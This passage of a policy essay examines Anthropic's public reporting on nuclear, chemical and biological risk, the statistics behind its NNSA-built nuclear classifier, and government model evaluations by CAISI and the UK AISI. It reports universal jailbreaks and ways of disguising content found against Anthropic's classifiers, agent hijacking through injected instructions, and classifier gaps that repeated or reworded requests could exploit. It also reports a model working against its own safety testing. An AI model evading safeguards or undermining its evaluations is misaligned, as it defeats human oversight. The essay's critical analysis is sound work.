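Three months later, in the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the failure threshold from 4.5 to 1.8, so a model would have to do much better before it caused concern. Anthropic said that further analysis and expert advice had led to the change, and that the new figure better reflected the problems people would face in a laboratory. That may be right, but the company changed the threshold after a model had come close to it. The change did not affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures, above both thresholds.

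The two cards also report different results for the older model, Opus 4.5. The first gives an average score of 0.668 and 5.8 failures, while the second gives 0.61 and 5.6. Anthropic may have regraded the protocols, but it does not explain the difference where it reports the new figures. The discrepancy is small and does not affect the conclusion. But if the NNSA had changed a threshold or revised a score between two models, nobody outside the programme would know.

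### Biology results that Anthropic withheld

Anthropic's public reporting on biology is also incomplete. In the Opus 4 card, it writes that it does not publish some thresholds and results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests because they are sensitive. It does share its complete assessment with its outside red-teamers and with the partners who test its models before release. Anthropic therefore holds the full biology results and shows them to selected outsiders, whereas its outside partner on nuclear weapons holds the full results and gives Anthropic a summary.

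The system cards also give the aims of government tests of biological risk but not the findings. CAISI red-teamed Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 for about a week each. For Opus 4.5, it examined whether the model could suggest accurate protocols and novel ideas for biological threats. The sections on this work are about as uninformative as the nuclear passage, but they do less damage to public knowledge because CAISI's tests added to Anthropic's own published biology results rather than replacing them.

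Secrecy can also limit a company's own understanding of the risks. Anthropic found it harder than it would have liked to rule out that Opus 4.5 could substantially help a state bioweapons programme. It wrote that its understanding of who might pose such a threat, and which capabilities they would need, was limited partly by restrictions on access to information. The problem is probably worse for nuclear weapons, because the law restricts much more of the relevant knowledge.

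### When the nuclear passage disappeared

The nuclear passage hardly changed between May 2025 and February 2026. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic removed a repeated word and added a link to its post about its nuclear conversation classifier. The Opus 4.6 card has the same text. In the Claude Sonnet 4.6 card, also from February 2026, Anthropic refers readers to the Opus 4.6 passage instead of including one.

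The next major card, published on 7 April, covered Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) has sections on chemical and biological risk but none on nuclear risk, so the passage was dropped between the February cards and this one. In the introduction, Anthropic says that external groups, including government organisations, tested the model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others. It does not name the organisations or say which of them tested for nuclear risk, so this is weak evidence that the NNSA was still involved.

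Later cards kept the new format. Anthropic (2026) defines its weapons thresholds entirely in chemical and biological terms in the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 lists chemical and biological evaluations in its contents but no nuclear section. On its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises the cards, Anthropic (2026) discusses the weapons risks of Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which date from September and October 2026, in the same terms.

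### Whether a change of policy explains it

The most likely cause is a rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2023) published the first version in September 2023 and has revised it several times. In an earlier version, Anthropic set its weapons thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, so a card that applied the policy had to deal with nuclear risk somehow, even if only by pointing to the NNSA. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new version, lists the four categories of catastrophic risk that the policy now covers:

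- known chemical and biological weapons
- novel chemical and biological weapons
- sabotage by AI models
- automated research and development

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the rewritten policy, notes that Anthropic promises to keep at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. The policy has no nuclear category, so it contains no equivalent promise for nuclear weapons.

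The government's break with Anthropic is unlikely to have caused the narrower scope, because President Trump's order to agencies came on 27 February, three days after the new policy took effect. The dispute had already been going on for months, but a comprehensive rewrite of a safety policy would be a strange response to an argument about military contracts.

The rewrite explains why Anthropic no longer had to mention nuclear risk, but not why it chose to stop. The Mythos Preview card is about 245 pages long and covers many subjects outside the policy, including how the model reacts when someone repeatedly sends it "hi", so it had room for five sentences about the NNSA. The order to agencies may have contributed. By April, Anthropic was suing the government, and the old statement that it "has maintained a formal partnership" with the NNSA may have been out of date or awkward to repeat.

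Anthropic does not explain the omission in its list of changes to the policy or in the Risk Report's appendix on how it prioritises threats. The list describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and does not mention nuclear weapons. The appendix gives criteria such as the likely damage, whether AI clearly adds to the danger, and how common and harmful such attacks have been. Nuclear terrorism might score poorly on the last two, because a would-be bomb maker still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which a chatbot cannot supply, and nobody has yet carried out a nuclear terrorist attack. This is only a guess at Anthropic's reasoning, since the appendix does not apply the criteria to nuclear weapons.

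### Chemistry went the other way

In May 2025, chemical risk was in a similar position to nuclear risk. Anthropic ran no chemical tests because it was prioritizing biology, and it relied on unpublished analysis by the British and American AI institutes. Thirteen months later, the Fable 5 card reported a chemical weapons trial in which seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better. Expert red-teamers rated the model's help at or near the level of a specialist, especially in choosing between candidate chemicals and planning how to obtain materials without attracting attention. They also described weaknesses, including arithmetic errors and invented quantities that the model presented as confidently as real ones.

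Anthropic published its findings without giving usable instructions. It reported the number of participants, the comparison group and the kinds of mistakes the model made, but left out the names of the chemicals and the details of the plans. A report on testing a model for nuclear risk could follow the same format, although the experts would need clearances and the NNSA would have to approve the text.

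Anthropic's handling of chemical risk also makes it harder to blame classified testing for the lack of company nuclear tests. In 2025, Anthropic left chemical risk to others as well, even though no Restricted Data prevented it from testing. Limited staff and a focus on pandemics could therefore explain both gaps. Anthropic later built chemical tests when its priorities changed, but it has published no nuclear tests to replace the passage it dropped.

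### What unclassified nuclear questions can show

OpenAI's earlier system cards, including the one for o1, reported results on unclassified nuclear questions. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risk from the categories it formally tracks to a group for further research. It narrowed its policy before Anthropic did, although no public account describes the NNSA testing OpenAI's models. This suggests that both companies came to see nuclear weapons as a lower priority than biology, and that classified testing was at most part of the reason.

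An unclassified question set can cover reactor physics, the handling of radioactive material, export controls on specialised equipment and the history of weapons programmes. Examiners can publish the scores, compare models with human experts and track progress from one model to the next. Other researchers can check the answer key.

A set of ordinary nuclear engineering questions works best as what Anthropic calls a "rule-out" test, which can show that a model is below a dangerous level of ability. A model that fails it is unlikely to guide someone through the secret steps of building a bomb. Passing is much less informative, since many engineering graduates would pass and very few of them could build one.

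The biology tests suggest that this kind of evidence soon stops being useful. In one set of virology questions with images, human experts averaged 22.1%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten that average before Anthropic tested Opus 4, and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. By February 2026, models did so well on Anthropic's automated tests for the higher biological threshold that the company considered the tests largely useless for ruling out danger. It turned to trials with people and to expert red-teaming instead. An open nuclear question set from 2024 would probably have become just as uninformative, whatever OpenAI and Anthropic had decided about their policies.

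Testers can make questions harder without making them secret. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, as a stand-in for designing dangerous ones. Biologists with PhDs scored 14% on some of them, while Opus 4.6 scored about 60% on the whole set. But Anthropic found the results hard to interpret, because nobody knows what score on harmless problems would indicate danger. Difficult problems from civilian nuclear engineering would have the same drawback.

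Unclassified questions cannot test whether a model gets the classified steps right, since only people with access to Restricted Data can grade those answers. A planning trial like the one in the Opus 4 card would be even harder to run outside a classified setting, because participants would be writing designs that might count as Restricted Data and the grading rubric would list the steps that matter most. The strongest argument for the NNSA's involvement is that companies are least able to run the most realistic kind of test on their own.

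The case is weaker for radiological weapons, which Anthropic's passage grouped with nuclear ones. A "dirty bomb" uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, which could come from a hospital or a factory. It requires no nuclear weapon design, so much of the relevant knowledge falls outside Restricted Data. A company could test its models for that knowledge and publish a score without waiting for the NNSA, though it would still have to keep dangerous details out of its report, as testers do in biology.

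### How much of a published card outsiders can verify

Outsiders cannot always verify published results. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. (CAISS is Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety and is unrelated to the US government's CAISI.) The researchers assessed the documents rather than the models. They found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, because these depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, proprietary methods, very large amounts of computing power or settings unavailable to ordinary customers.

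Simula found similar practices across the industry. It rated Anthropic above OpenAI and Google for comparing its models with competitors' and for disclosing when test questions had leaked into the training data. However, Anthropic had stopped giving some details about such leaks.

Simula's researchers were more critical of how Anthropic presented bad news. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test it. Anthropic included this finding in the card, but Simula thought it did so quietly, under a reassuring headline. Simula could make this criticism only because the card included the institute's result, so anyone could compare it with the headline. If a classified test had found something equally worrying, readers would have had no published result to check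 the headline against.

Outsiders also need access to a model to reproduce its test results. When Simula published its analysis, Anthropic had shut down both models worldwide to comply with an emergency US export control directive, so for a time outsiders could not reproduce even the results they otherwise could have. They could still check the card for internal consistency and compare it with earlier cards. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* did this for a later model, tracing Anthropic's newest automated test for novel biological weapons to a card from 28 May 2026.

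Comparing cards in this way would also show a reader that a subject had disappeared. Simula mentions the missing details about training data in its summary of findings, but not the nuclear passage, which had been absent from Anthropic's major cards since April.

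## The nuclear conversation classifier and its published figures

The partnership between Anthropic and the NNSA has produced one set of public figures, which describe the nuclear classifier that Anthropic announced in August 2025. In a test on artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and flagged none of the benign ones. These figures measure the performance of a safeguard, not Claude's nuclear knowledge. The classifier judges what a conversation is about, so it could have scored just as well if Claude knew nothing about nuclear weapons.

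### How the two sides built it

The work began with the NNSA's list of warning signs, or indicators. Anthropic says they were meant to separate possible weapons development from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy, but it does not describe their content. The list was probably unclassified but still controlled, since Anthropic's staff were allowed to see it.

An indicator can help identify people seeking a secret without revealing the secret itself. The biscuit maker in the earlier example could keep its recipe private while asking a chatbot company to watch for people who want to match one brand's flavour exactly, or who ask how to buy spices without the supplier noticing.

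Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier. They could not test it on the most realistic material, because the NNSA had to keep some of its information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. So the NNSA supplied example prompts that it could share, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300. Because no user had written the synthetic prompts, Anthropic could share them freely with the agency.

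Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier using the agency's feedback, and the two repeated the cycle.

During these checks, the NNSA's experts could draw on everything they knew without explaining any of it. Labelling a question "concerning" does not confirm that any particular answer is correct, so it largely avoids the problem that arises when cleared experts grade a model's answers. However, someone with the labels for hundreds of slightly different prompts could work out roughly where the government draws the line, which would be a good reason not to publish the full set.

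The NNSA would also have had to leave any secret sign of a weapons project off its list, even if it was one of the clearest. Someone could then ask about that sign without setting off the classifier. The classifier would still score very well, because the test prompts came from the agency's shareable examples and would not include the sign either. The 94.8% applies only to the kinds of question that the NNSA could describe, and outsiders cannot tell how much that leaves out.

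### Working back from the percentages

Anthropic gives percentages instead of counts in the text of its post, but readers can work out the approximate counts. The classifier labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It produced no false positives, so every error was a concerning prompt that it missed. These misses made up 3.8% of all the prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones, which means about 73% of the prompts were concerning (3.8 ÷ 5.2).

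The counts also have to be whole numbers. If the figures come from a single set of more than 300 prompts, the smallest totals that fit all the percentages are 312 to 319. The classifier would then have missed 12 of about 230 concerning prompts and correctly labelled all of the 79 to 90 benign ones. The calculations below use one combination that fits, 232 concerning prompts and 81 benign ones.

The overall accuracy, which Anthropic and the news coverage presented as the main result, depends heavily on this mix. A classifier that flagged every prompt would have been right 73% of the time. In real use, where nearly all conversations are harmless, a classifier that never flagged anything would be almost 100% accurate but useless. Separate rates for the concerning prompts the classifier misses and the benign ones it flags are more informative.

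Reporters can easily confuse these two errors. Axios corrected its story to explain that 5.2% was the share of harmful conversations labelled benign, not the reverse. Flagging 5.2% of benign conversations would mostly inconvenience students and engineers, but missing 5.2% of harmful ones lets some weapons questions through.

The classifier missed 12 of 232 concerning prompts, so the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 91% to 97%. This interval is accurate only if the prompts are a random sample of the concerning questions people might ask. But Anthropic generated them from a shared set of examples, so many probably resemble one another and the true uncertainty is larger.

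The classifier flagged none of the 81 benign prompts, which at 95% confidence rules out only false positive rates above about 3.6%. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of benign conversations would still have about a 5% chance of producing this result. Anthropic was therefore too optimistic when it wrote that the result suggested the classifier "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning".

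To rule out a false-positive rate above 0.1%, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 benign prompts and find no errors. Producing these prompts would probably take little work, because the NNSA's experts would not have to spend long on questions about radiotherapy or reactor coursework.

### How often a flag would be right

Anthropic says nuclear conversations are rare but does not say how many of them are concerning. Suppose one in 1,000 is. Out of 100,000 nuclear conversations, 100 would be concerning, and the classifier would catch about 95 of them. If its false positive rate were 1%, it would also flag 999 of the 99,900 benign conversations, and only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

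The table shows the share of flags that would be correct under other assumptions. The detection rate is 94.8% throughout. The numbers of concerning conversations are invented, but all three false positive rates are compatible with Anthropic's test.

| Concerning share of nuclear conversations | False positive rate of 0.1% | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 3.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
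| 1 in 100 | 91% | 49% | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 9% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

So Anthropic's test result is consistent with a classifier whose flags could be nearly all correct or nearly all wrong. How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag only prompts a review, Anthropic can tolerate many wrong ones, but if it ends a conversation or closes an account, even a few are a serious problem. Anthropic describes the classifier as a way to monitor conversations and identify misuse, but does not say what happens to a user whose conversation still looks concerning after review.

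Anthropic could publish the share of real nuclear conversations that the classifier flags without revealing any nuclear secret or private conversation. This would give readers a much better idea of the false positive rate than reporting no errors on about 80 artificial prompts. If the classifier flagged 200 of every 100,000 nuclear conversations, for example, the false positive rate could not be much above 0.2%, even if every flag were wrong.

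### Whether the test prompts were new

A classifier usually does better on examples that its developers used to improve it than on new ones. Developers therefore normally set some examples aside and use them only for the final test. Anthropic does not say whether it did this.

Its account of the repeated cycle leaves unclear whether Anthropic generated new prompts for each round. If it did, the final figures could come from a fair test, but if it used the same prompts throughout, the 94.8% partly reflects corrections made in response to those prompts. Axios reported that Anthropic used the material to "train and test" the classifier, which hints at some overlap. But the article seems to confuse the NNSA's list of indicators with the synthetic prompts, so its wording is weak evidence. Anthropic also calls the testing "preliminary", so the figures may come from an early round, before later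 improvements.

Setting prompts aside for the final test would have made the results more trustworthy but less precise. The published percentages would fit a test of only 79 prompts, in which the classifier missed three of 58 concerning prompts and correctly labelled all 21 benign ones. A test that small would rule out only false positive rates above about 13%. The figures are strongest if Anthropic generated a new set of more than 300 prompts for the final round. Anthropic could clarify this by stating which prompts it used.

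Even new prompts would have been easier to classify than real conversations if Anthropic had generated them in the same way. The company acknowledges that its synthetic data contained clear examples, and that real traffic was "more complex and surprising". Someone seeking help with a weapon also has a reason to disguise the request, such as with code words. Anthropic addressed this problem in a later, separate system for stopping jailbreaks by replacing two classifiers, one for requests and one for replies, with a single classifier that assesses each reply in the context of the request. The change cut successful jailbreaks by human red-teamers by more than half, but needed 50% more computing power. This improvement suggests that a classifier can miss a good deal without the whole exchange.

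People can also try more than once, and the classifier's misses probably cluster around certain ways of asking. If they were random, someone who needed to hold five separate conversations would avoid detection in all five about once in 2.6 million attempts. But a user who found wording that worked could keep using it, so the 5.2% miss rate may be a better measure of how hard it is to find a gap than of how hard it is to exploit one.

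### What happened on real conversations

When Anthropic announced the classifier, it was already running it on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. It did not give the percentage. If the classifier had scanned a tenth of conversations, for example, it would have caught fewer than a tenth of the concerning ones, however well it performed in tests.

The classifier soon produced false positives in real use. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic does not say how many it flagged by mistake. It also does not name the events, but they probably included the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025.

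A second step, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, corrected these errors. An automated system reviewed several flagged conversations together, which gave it enough context to recognise harmless discussion of current events. A step like this can make a poor first filter much more useful. In the example where one in 1,000 conversations is concerning and the false positive rate is 3.6%, only 2.6% of flags are correct. If the second step cleared 95% of the false positives and kept all the correct flags, that share would rise to about 35%.

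The second step only processes flagged conversations, so it cannot recover any that the classifier misses. It might also miss a real attempt to get help with a weapon if that attempt were grouped with dozens of conversations about the news, because a summary of the group might describe them all as harmless. Anthropic reports no such case, but it also gives no detection rate for the two steps combined.

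The best evidence that the classifier catches concerning conversations in real use comes from Anthropic's own red-teamers. The classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts that they sent during routine tests, without knowing it was running. They could not have adapted their prompts to it, which makes the result more convincing than another test on synthetic prompts. However, Anthropic does not say how many prompts they sent or whether the classifier missed any. It also gives no example of the classifier catching a real user who was seeking help with a weapon, though such users may be so rare that there were none to catch.

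The NNSA seems to have had a smaller role once the classifier was running. It had checked the results on the synthetic prompts, but Anthropic writes that "we" determined that the flagged news conversations were benign. Staff without access to Restricted Data can easily judge a discussion of current events, but they might find a technical conversation much harder, and Anthropic's duty to protect its users would limit what it could show the agency. Synthetic prompts avoided that problem during development. Anthropic could still write an artificial version of a difficult real conversation and ask the NNSA about that, but it does not say whether it does.

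### The objection that there is nothing to protect

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation critical of the AI industry, questioned the classifier's purpose in comments to WIRED. Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon as a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

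The same argument would apply to the NNSA's red-teaming. If a model was never trained on any secrets, testers learn little about its safeguards when it fails to reveal them. A company that announced this result would be taking credit for preventing something that could not have happened. The classifier's figures do not rebut this criticism, because they would be the same whatever Claude had learned in training.

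The weakest part of Khlaaf's argument is the assumption that a model needs access to secret documents. The Department of Energy has a "no comment" policy because classified information sometimes appears in open sources, and a model trained on much of the internet could have absorbed some of it. A model may also be able to infer things its sources do not state, as Howard Morland did for his article on the hydrogen bomb.

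This reply has become stronger as models have improved. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports better performance in "novel mathematical and scientific reasoning". A model that is better at solving new problems depends less on what its training data states outright. Reasoning still has limits, because some of what weapons laboratories know comes from unpublished experiments. Outsiders can't tell how far a model could get without those results.

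Secret facts are also only part of what a weapons programme needs. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) argues that language models may soon replace some of the skilled people that a country has needed to design a bomb and conceal the work. A model that knew only unclassified engineering could still help an inexperienced team by patiently teaching it. The paper supports this concern with a simulation in which covert programmes become more likely to succeed if the technology that helps them improves faster than the technology for detecting them. The simulation depends on assumed rates of improvement, and the paper acknowledges that little systematic research exists on what language models contribute.

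The classifier could be useful even if Khlaaf is right about Claude's knowledge. Someone who asks for help with a nuclear weapon and gets nonsense has still revealed a dangerous intention, and Anthropic could close the account or alert the authorities. The classifier's value would then depend on how many people with such intentions ask Claude for help. But it would not show that Claude had been dangerous, so Khlaaf would still have a point about how Anthropic presented the classifier.

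The NNSA could settle much of this disagreement with a one-sentence finding, since its experts can compare Claude's answers with the classified facts. Neither the agency nor Anthropic has said whether Claude's answers contained anything of value.

### Whether the classifier watches for the right thing

Another reason for doubt is that most would-be attackers may be limited by something other than a lack of knowledge. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, held a series of workshops on AI and nuclear security with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Participating experts identified the theft of material usable in a nuclear device and the sabotage of a nuclear facility as the most severe outcomes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) concludes that an attacker's main obstacle is obtaining high-quality nuclear material, and that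 hazardous knowledge matters less. It suggests that better security at nuclear sites may therefore be more useful than focusing on AI models' capabilities.

A conversation that helps someone steal nuclear material may not look like one about nuclear weapons. The experts worried that models could combine scattered public information about a site's layout, operations or suppliers, help refine a plan of attack, or write convincing messages to deceive staff. Attackers could use the same abilities against a power grid or a port. The NNSA's indicators were for conversations about nuclear weapons development, so the classifier may miss this kind of planning. The agency may have included signs of theft or sabotage, but Anthropic does not mention them in its description of the list.

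The workshops are weaker evidence about weapons design. The Forum chose to focus on the security of civilian sites, partly because assessing weapons development would have required highly classified information. Its conclusion about the main obstacle fits the history of the subject, but its experts did not test whether a model could help a group that already had the material. A country with its own enrichment plant is in roughly that position, and knowledge of weapons design would matter more to it.

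### Later figures and other companies

The August 2025 figures appear to be the only ones Anthropic has published for the nuclear classifier. The company has been more open about similar safeguards in other fields. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says it tests its chemical and biological classifiers with bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find ways past a safeguard. In the card for Fable 5.1, it says the model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but acknowledges that they will still block some harmless requests because it wanted a wider safety margin against cyberattacks.

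A bug bounty for the nuclear classifier would be easier to run than a public test of Claude's nuclear knowledge. Participants would only have to find a prompt that the NNSA considers concerning but the classifier doesn't flag. Nobody would have to judge whether Claude's answer was correct. Anthropic would have to keep the successful prompts private, but it could publish the number of attempts and successes.

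The Responsible Scaling Policy no longer has a nuclear category, but Anthropic also maintains a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, including those under California's frontier AI transparency law. According to Anthropic's announcement, the framework covers how the company assesses and reduces radiological and nuclear threats. Anthropic could therefore still have internal reasons to measure the classifier's performance.

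Other developers could in principle use the same method. Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum and called the partnership a possible "blueprint". A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. That would be true if they received the finished classifier or the NNSA's list. With only a description of the method, each company would have to work with the agency to obtain indicators and have its results checked. Anthropic's account suggests that reconciling the two sides' rules on sharing information was harder than the technical work.

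Other companies show little sign of having adopted the classifier. In its January 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum mentions classifiers as one possible safeguard and links to Anthropic's post, but does not name any company that uses one for nuclear conversations. It also lists other options, such as removing certain information from models and limiting the sensitive material available online, and describes substantial uncertainty about which further measures are necessary and which industry should take them. Five months after Anthropic offered its blueprint, the Forum was evidently not recommending it as an industry standard.

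Companies may still have adopted the method privately. The Frontier Model Forum says on its nuclear work page that it will publish material only after careful expert review, and a developer might prefer not to tell attackers how it monitors conversations. But a company could confirm that it has a nuclear classifier without explaining how it works, as Anthropic did.

The Forum plans to design tests of dangerous nuclear capabilities that do not use sensitive or classified information. Results from such tests would help the public more than wider adoption of the classifier, because they would show what the models can do.

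## Government tests whose findings were published

Government testers have published results on hacking and several other security-sensitive subjects, though not on nuclear weapons. American officials have told the public much more about Chinese models than about the American models that developers hand over voluntarily.

### Two joint reports in 2024

The US and British institutes, both then called AI Safety Institutes, published joint reports on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 a month later. Each report compared the new model with earlier ones on biology, hacking and software development. In the US institute's tests on 40 public hacking challenges, Claude solved 13 (32.5%) and o1 solved 18 (45%), while the best earlier model solved 14 (35%).

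The report on Claude also contained bad news. The testers tried publicly known jailbreaks on the model's built-in safeguards, and most of them worked.

The NNSA was testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet in secret that same autumn. The institutes published scores, comparisons and a weakness they had found, but the public learned only that the NNSA's test was taking place. The subjects of the tests explain part of the difference, since the institutes could use public hacking challenges while the NNSA had to keep the correct answers secret.

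### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

In September 2025 the American institute, by then renamed CAISI, published NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It covers three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. CAISI ran 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some of the 19 were public, and others were private benchmarks that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

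When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Testers also tried to hijack AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) by slipping them malicious instructions in a simulated environment. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow the instructions.

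Outsiders can check much of this because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can rerun the public benchmarks. For the private benchmarks, readers have only CAISI's scores and its description of the method.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summed up the results as "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025) provides scores to test that summary. It compares a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, with six of the seven models in the September evaluation. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on seven of the eight benchmarks.

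| Benchmark | Subject | Best American model | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking challenges | 73.5 (GPT-5) | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting software flaws | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA | Advanced science questions | 86.9 (GPT-5) | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 90.2 (Opus 4) | 89.3 | 89.0 |
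| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.8 (GPT-5) | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.9 (GPT-5) | 84.3 | 77.6 |

Lutnick's description fits the hacking results, where GPT-5 was more than 30 points ahead of DeepSeek V3.1, but not the general knowledge results, where the gap was 1.2 points. Opus 4 scored 46.9% on Cybench, much closer to DeepSeek than to GPT-5. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, did worse than DeepSeek V3.1 at fixing software bugs.

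CAISI's key findings also omitted that Kimi had the highest score of any model on one of the mathematics tests, though the published table included the score. CAISI warned that its new scores for political censorship were not comparable with September's because it had added questions. Anthropic gave no such explanation when it reported a new score for Opus 4.5 in a later system card.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May 2026, reports as its main result that DeepSeek's newer model was about eight months behind the frontier. This means the best models had reached the same level roughly eight months earlier. CAISI estimated the lag by combining the model's results into one measure of capability and comparing it with the leading models over time.

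A single lag figure is easy to understand, but it averages over subjects where the gaps may differ widely. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, V4 Pro did best in mathematics, software engineering and natural science. Someone worried about hacking would need the separate cyber result. In the December table, an average would have combined Kimi's lead on one mathematics test with its 33-point deficit on Cybench.

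### Flaws in Anthropic's safeguards

American safeguards have also failed government tests, but the fullest public account comes from a company. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published 18 days before the DeepSeek evaluation, describes how CAISI and AISI attacked several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, a system for spotting and blocking jailbreaks, on models including Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

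The testers had far more help than an ordinary attacker would. Anthropic gave them models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to the protected ones. They also received internal documents about the safeguards and known weaknesses, and could see the classifiers' scores as they worked. They and Anthropic were in touch daily during critical phases.

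They found several universal jailbreaks, each of which works for many harmful requests. They also found ways to disguise harmful content from the classifiers. They found some of these flaws only after Anthropic had deployed the system. Anthropic patched some of the flaws, and it redesigned the safeguards in response to one jailbreak because it thought a patch would leave the underlying weakness in place.

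Anthropic gives no figures, such as how many jailbreaks the testers found, how long each one took or how many harmful requests then succeeded, and it does not say which institute found which flaw. Among the five levels of disclosure, this is more informative than a verdict but less informative than a score. Readers can tell that the safeguards improved but not by how much.

Still, the company published bad news about its own product, mostly after fixing the problems.

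OpenAI had a similar arrangement with the British institute. CyberScoop reported that the two worked together between May and August 2025 on safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with no guardrails.

### Whether CAISI published selectively

The DeepSeek evaluation and Anthropic's account give very different impressions of American safeguards, but both could be accurate. CAISI tried one common technique on the American reference models, which responded to 8% of malicious requests, whereas the testers at Anthropic had inside information and months to work. DeepSeek's models would presumably have done even worse against that kind of attack, so the comparison between the two countries probably holds. But someone who read only the DeepSeek evaluation would not know that CAISI's own staff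 had helped defeat an American company's defences.

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to research and publish evaluations of frontier models from China. NIST mentions an instruction to assess the capabilities of American models, but not one to publish the results. When NIST described its agreements with American developers in May 2026, it listed information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding of AI within government as benefits, but did not mention informing the public.

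CAISI's reports include American models for comparison. CAISI published GPT-5's Cybench score, for example, to compare Chinese models with it, but GPT-5 was already on sale. The agreements give CAISI access that outsiders can't get, to models before release and with their safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI has published no comparable table of results from those tests.

On biological and chemical weapons, which are among its main subjects, CAISI has published about as little about Chinese models as about American ones. Its key findings on DeepSeek's 2025 models and on Kimi do not cover these weapons.

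CAISI has ordinary reasons for treating the two groups differently. It can download an open-weight Chinese model without asking permission, and has no commercial secrets to protect when it publishes the results. American developers take part voluntarily and could withdraw if a report embarrassed them. Results from an unreleased model could also reveal a company's plans to its competitors. These are good reasons for delay, but the commercial ones become much weaker once the model is on sale. The 2024 report on Claude appeared after the model's release and included an embarrassing result.

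Politics may also have influenced which evaluations were published. Lutnick used the DeepSeek evaluation to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", and a list of weaknesses in American models would have undercut his argument. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's newly chosen head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. There is no sign that anyone altered a result, but selective publication would have been enough to give the public a flattering picture of American models.

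Unflattering results about an American model can reach the public even when the review is classified. In November 2024 the NSA examined several language models and found security concerns with Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, that it did not find with Claude, according to unnamed people familiar with the review. Their account appeared in a news report that the AI Incident Database reposted. Outsiders can't check what the concerns were, how serious they were or whether xAI has fixed them. The secrecy also hurts xAI, because it can't properly answer the finding in public.

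### The May 2026 agreements

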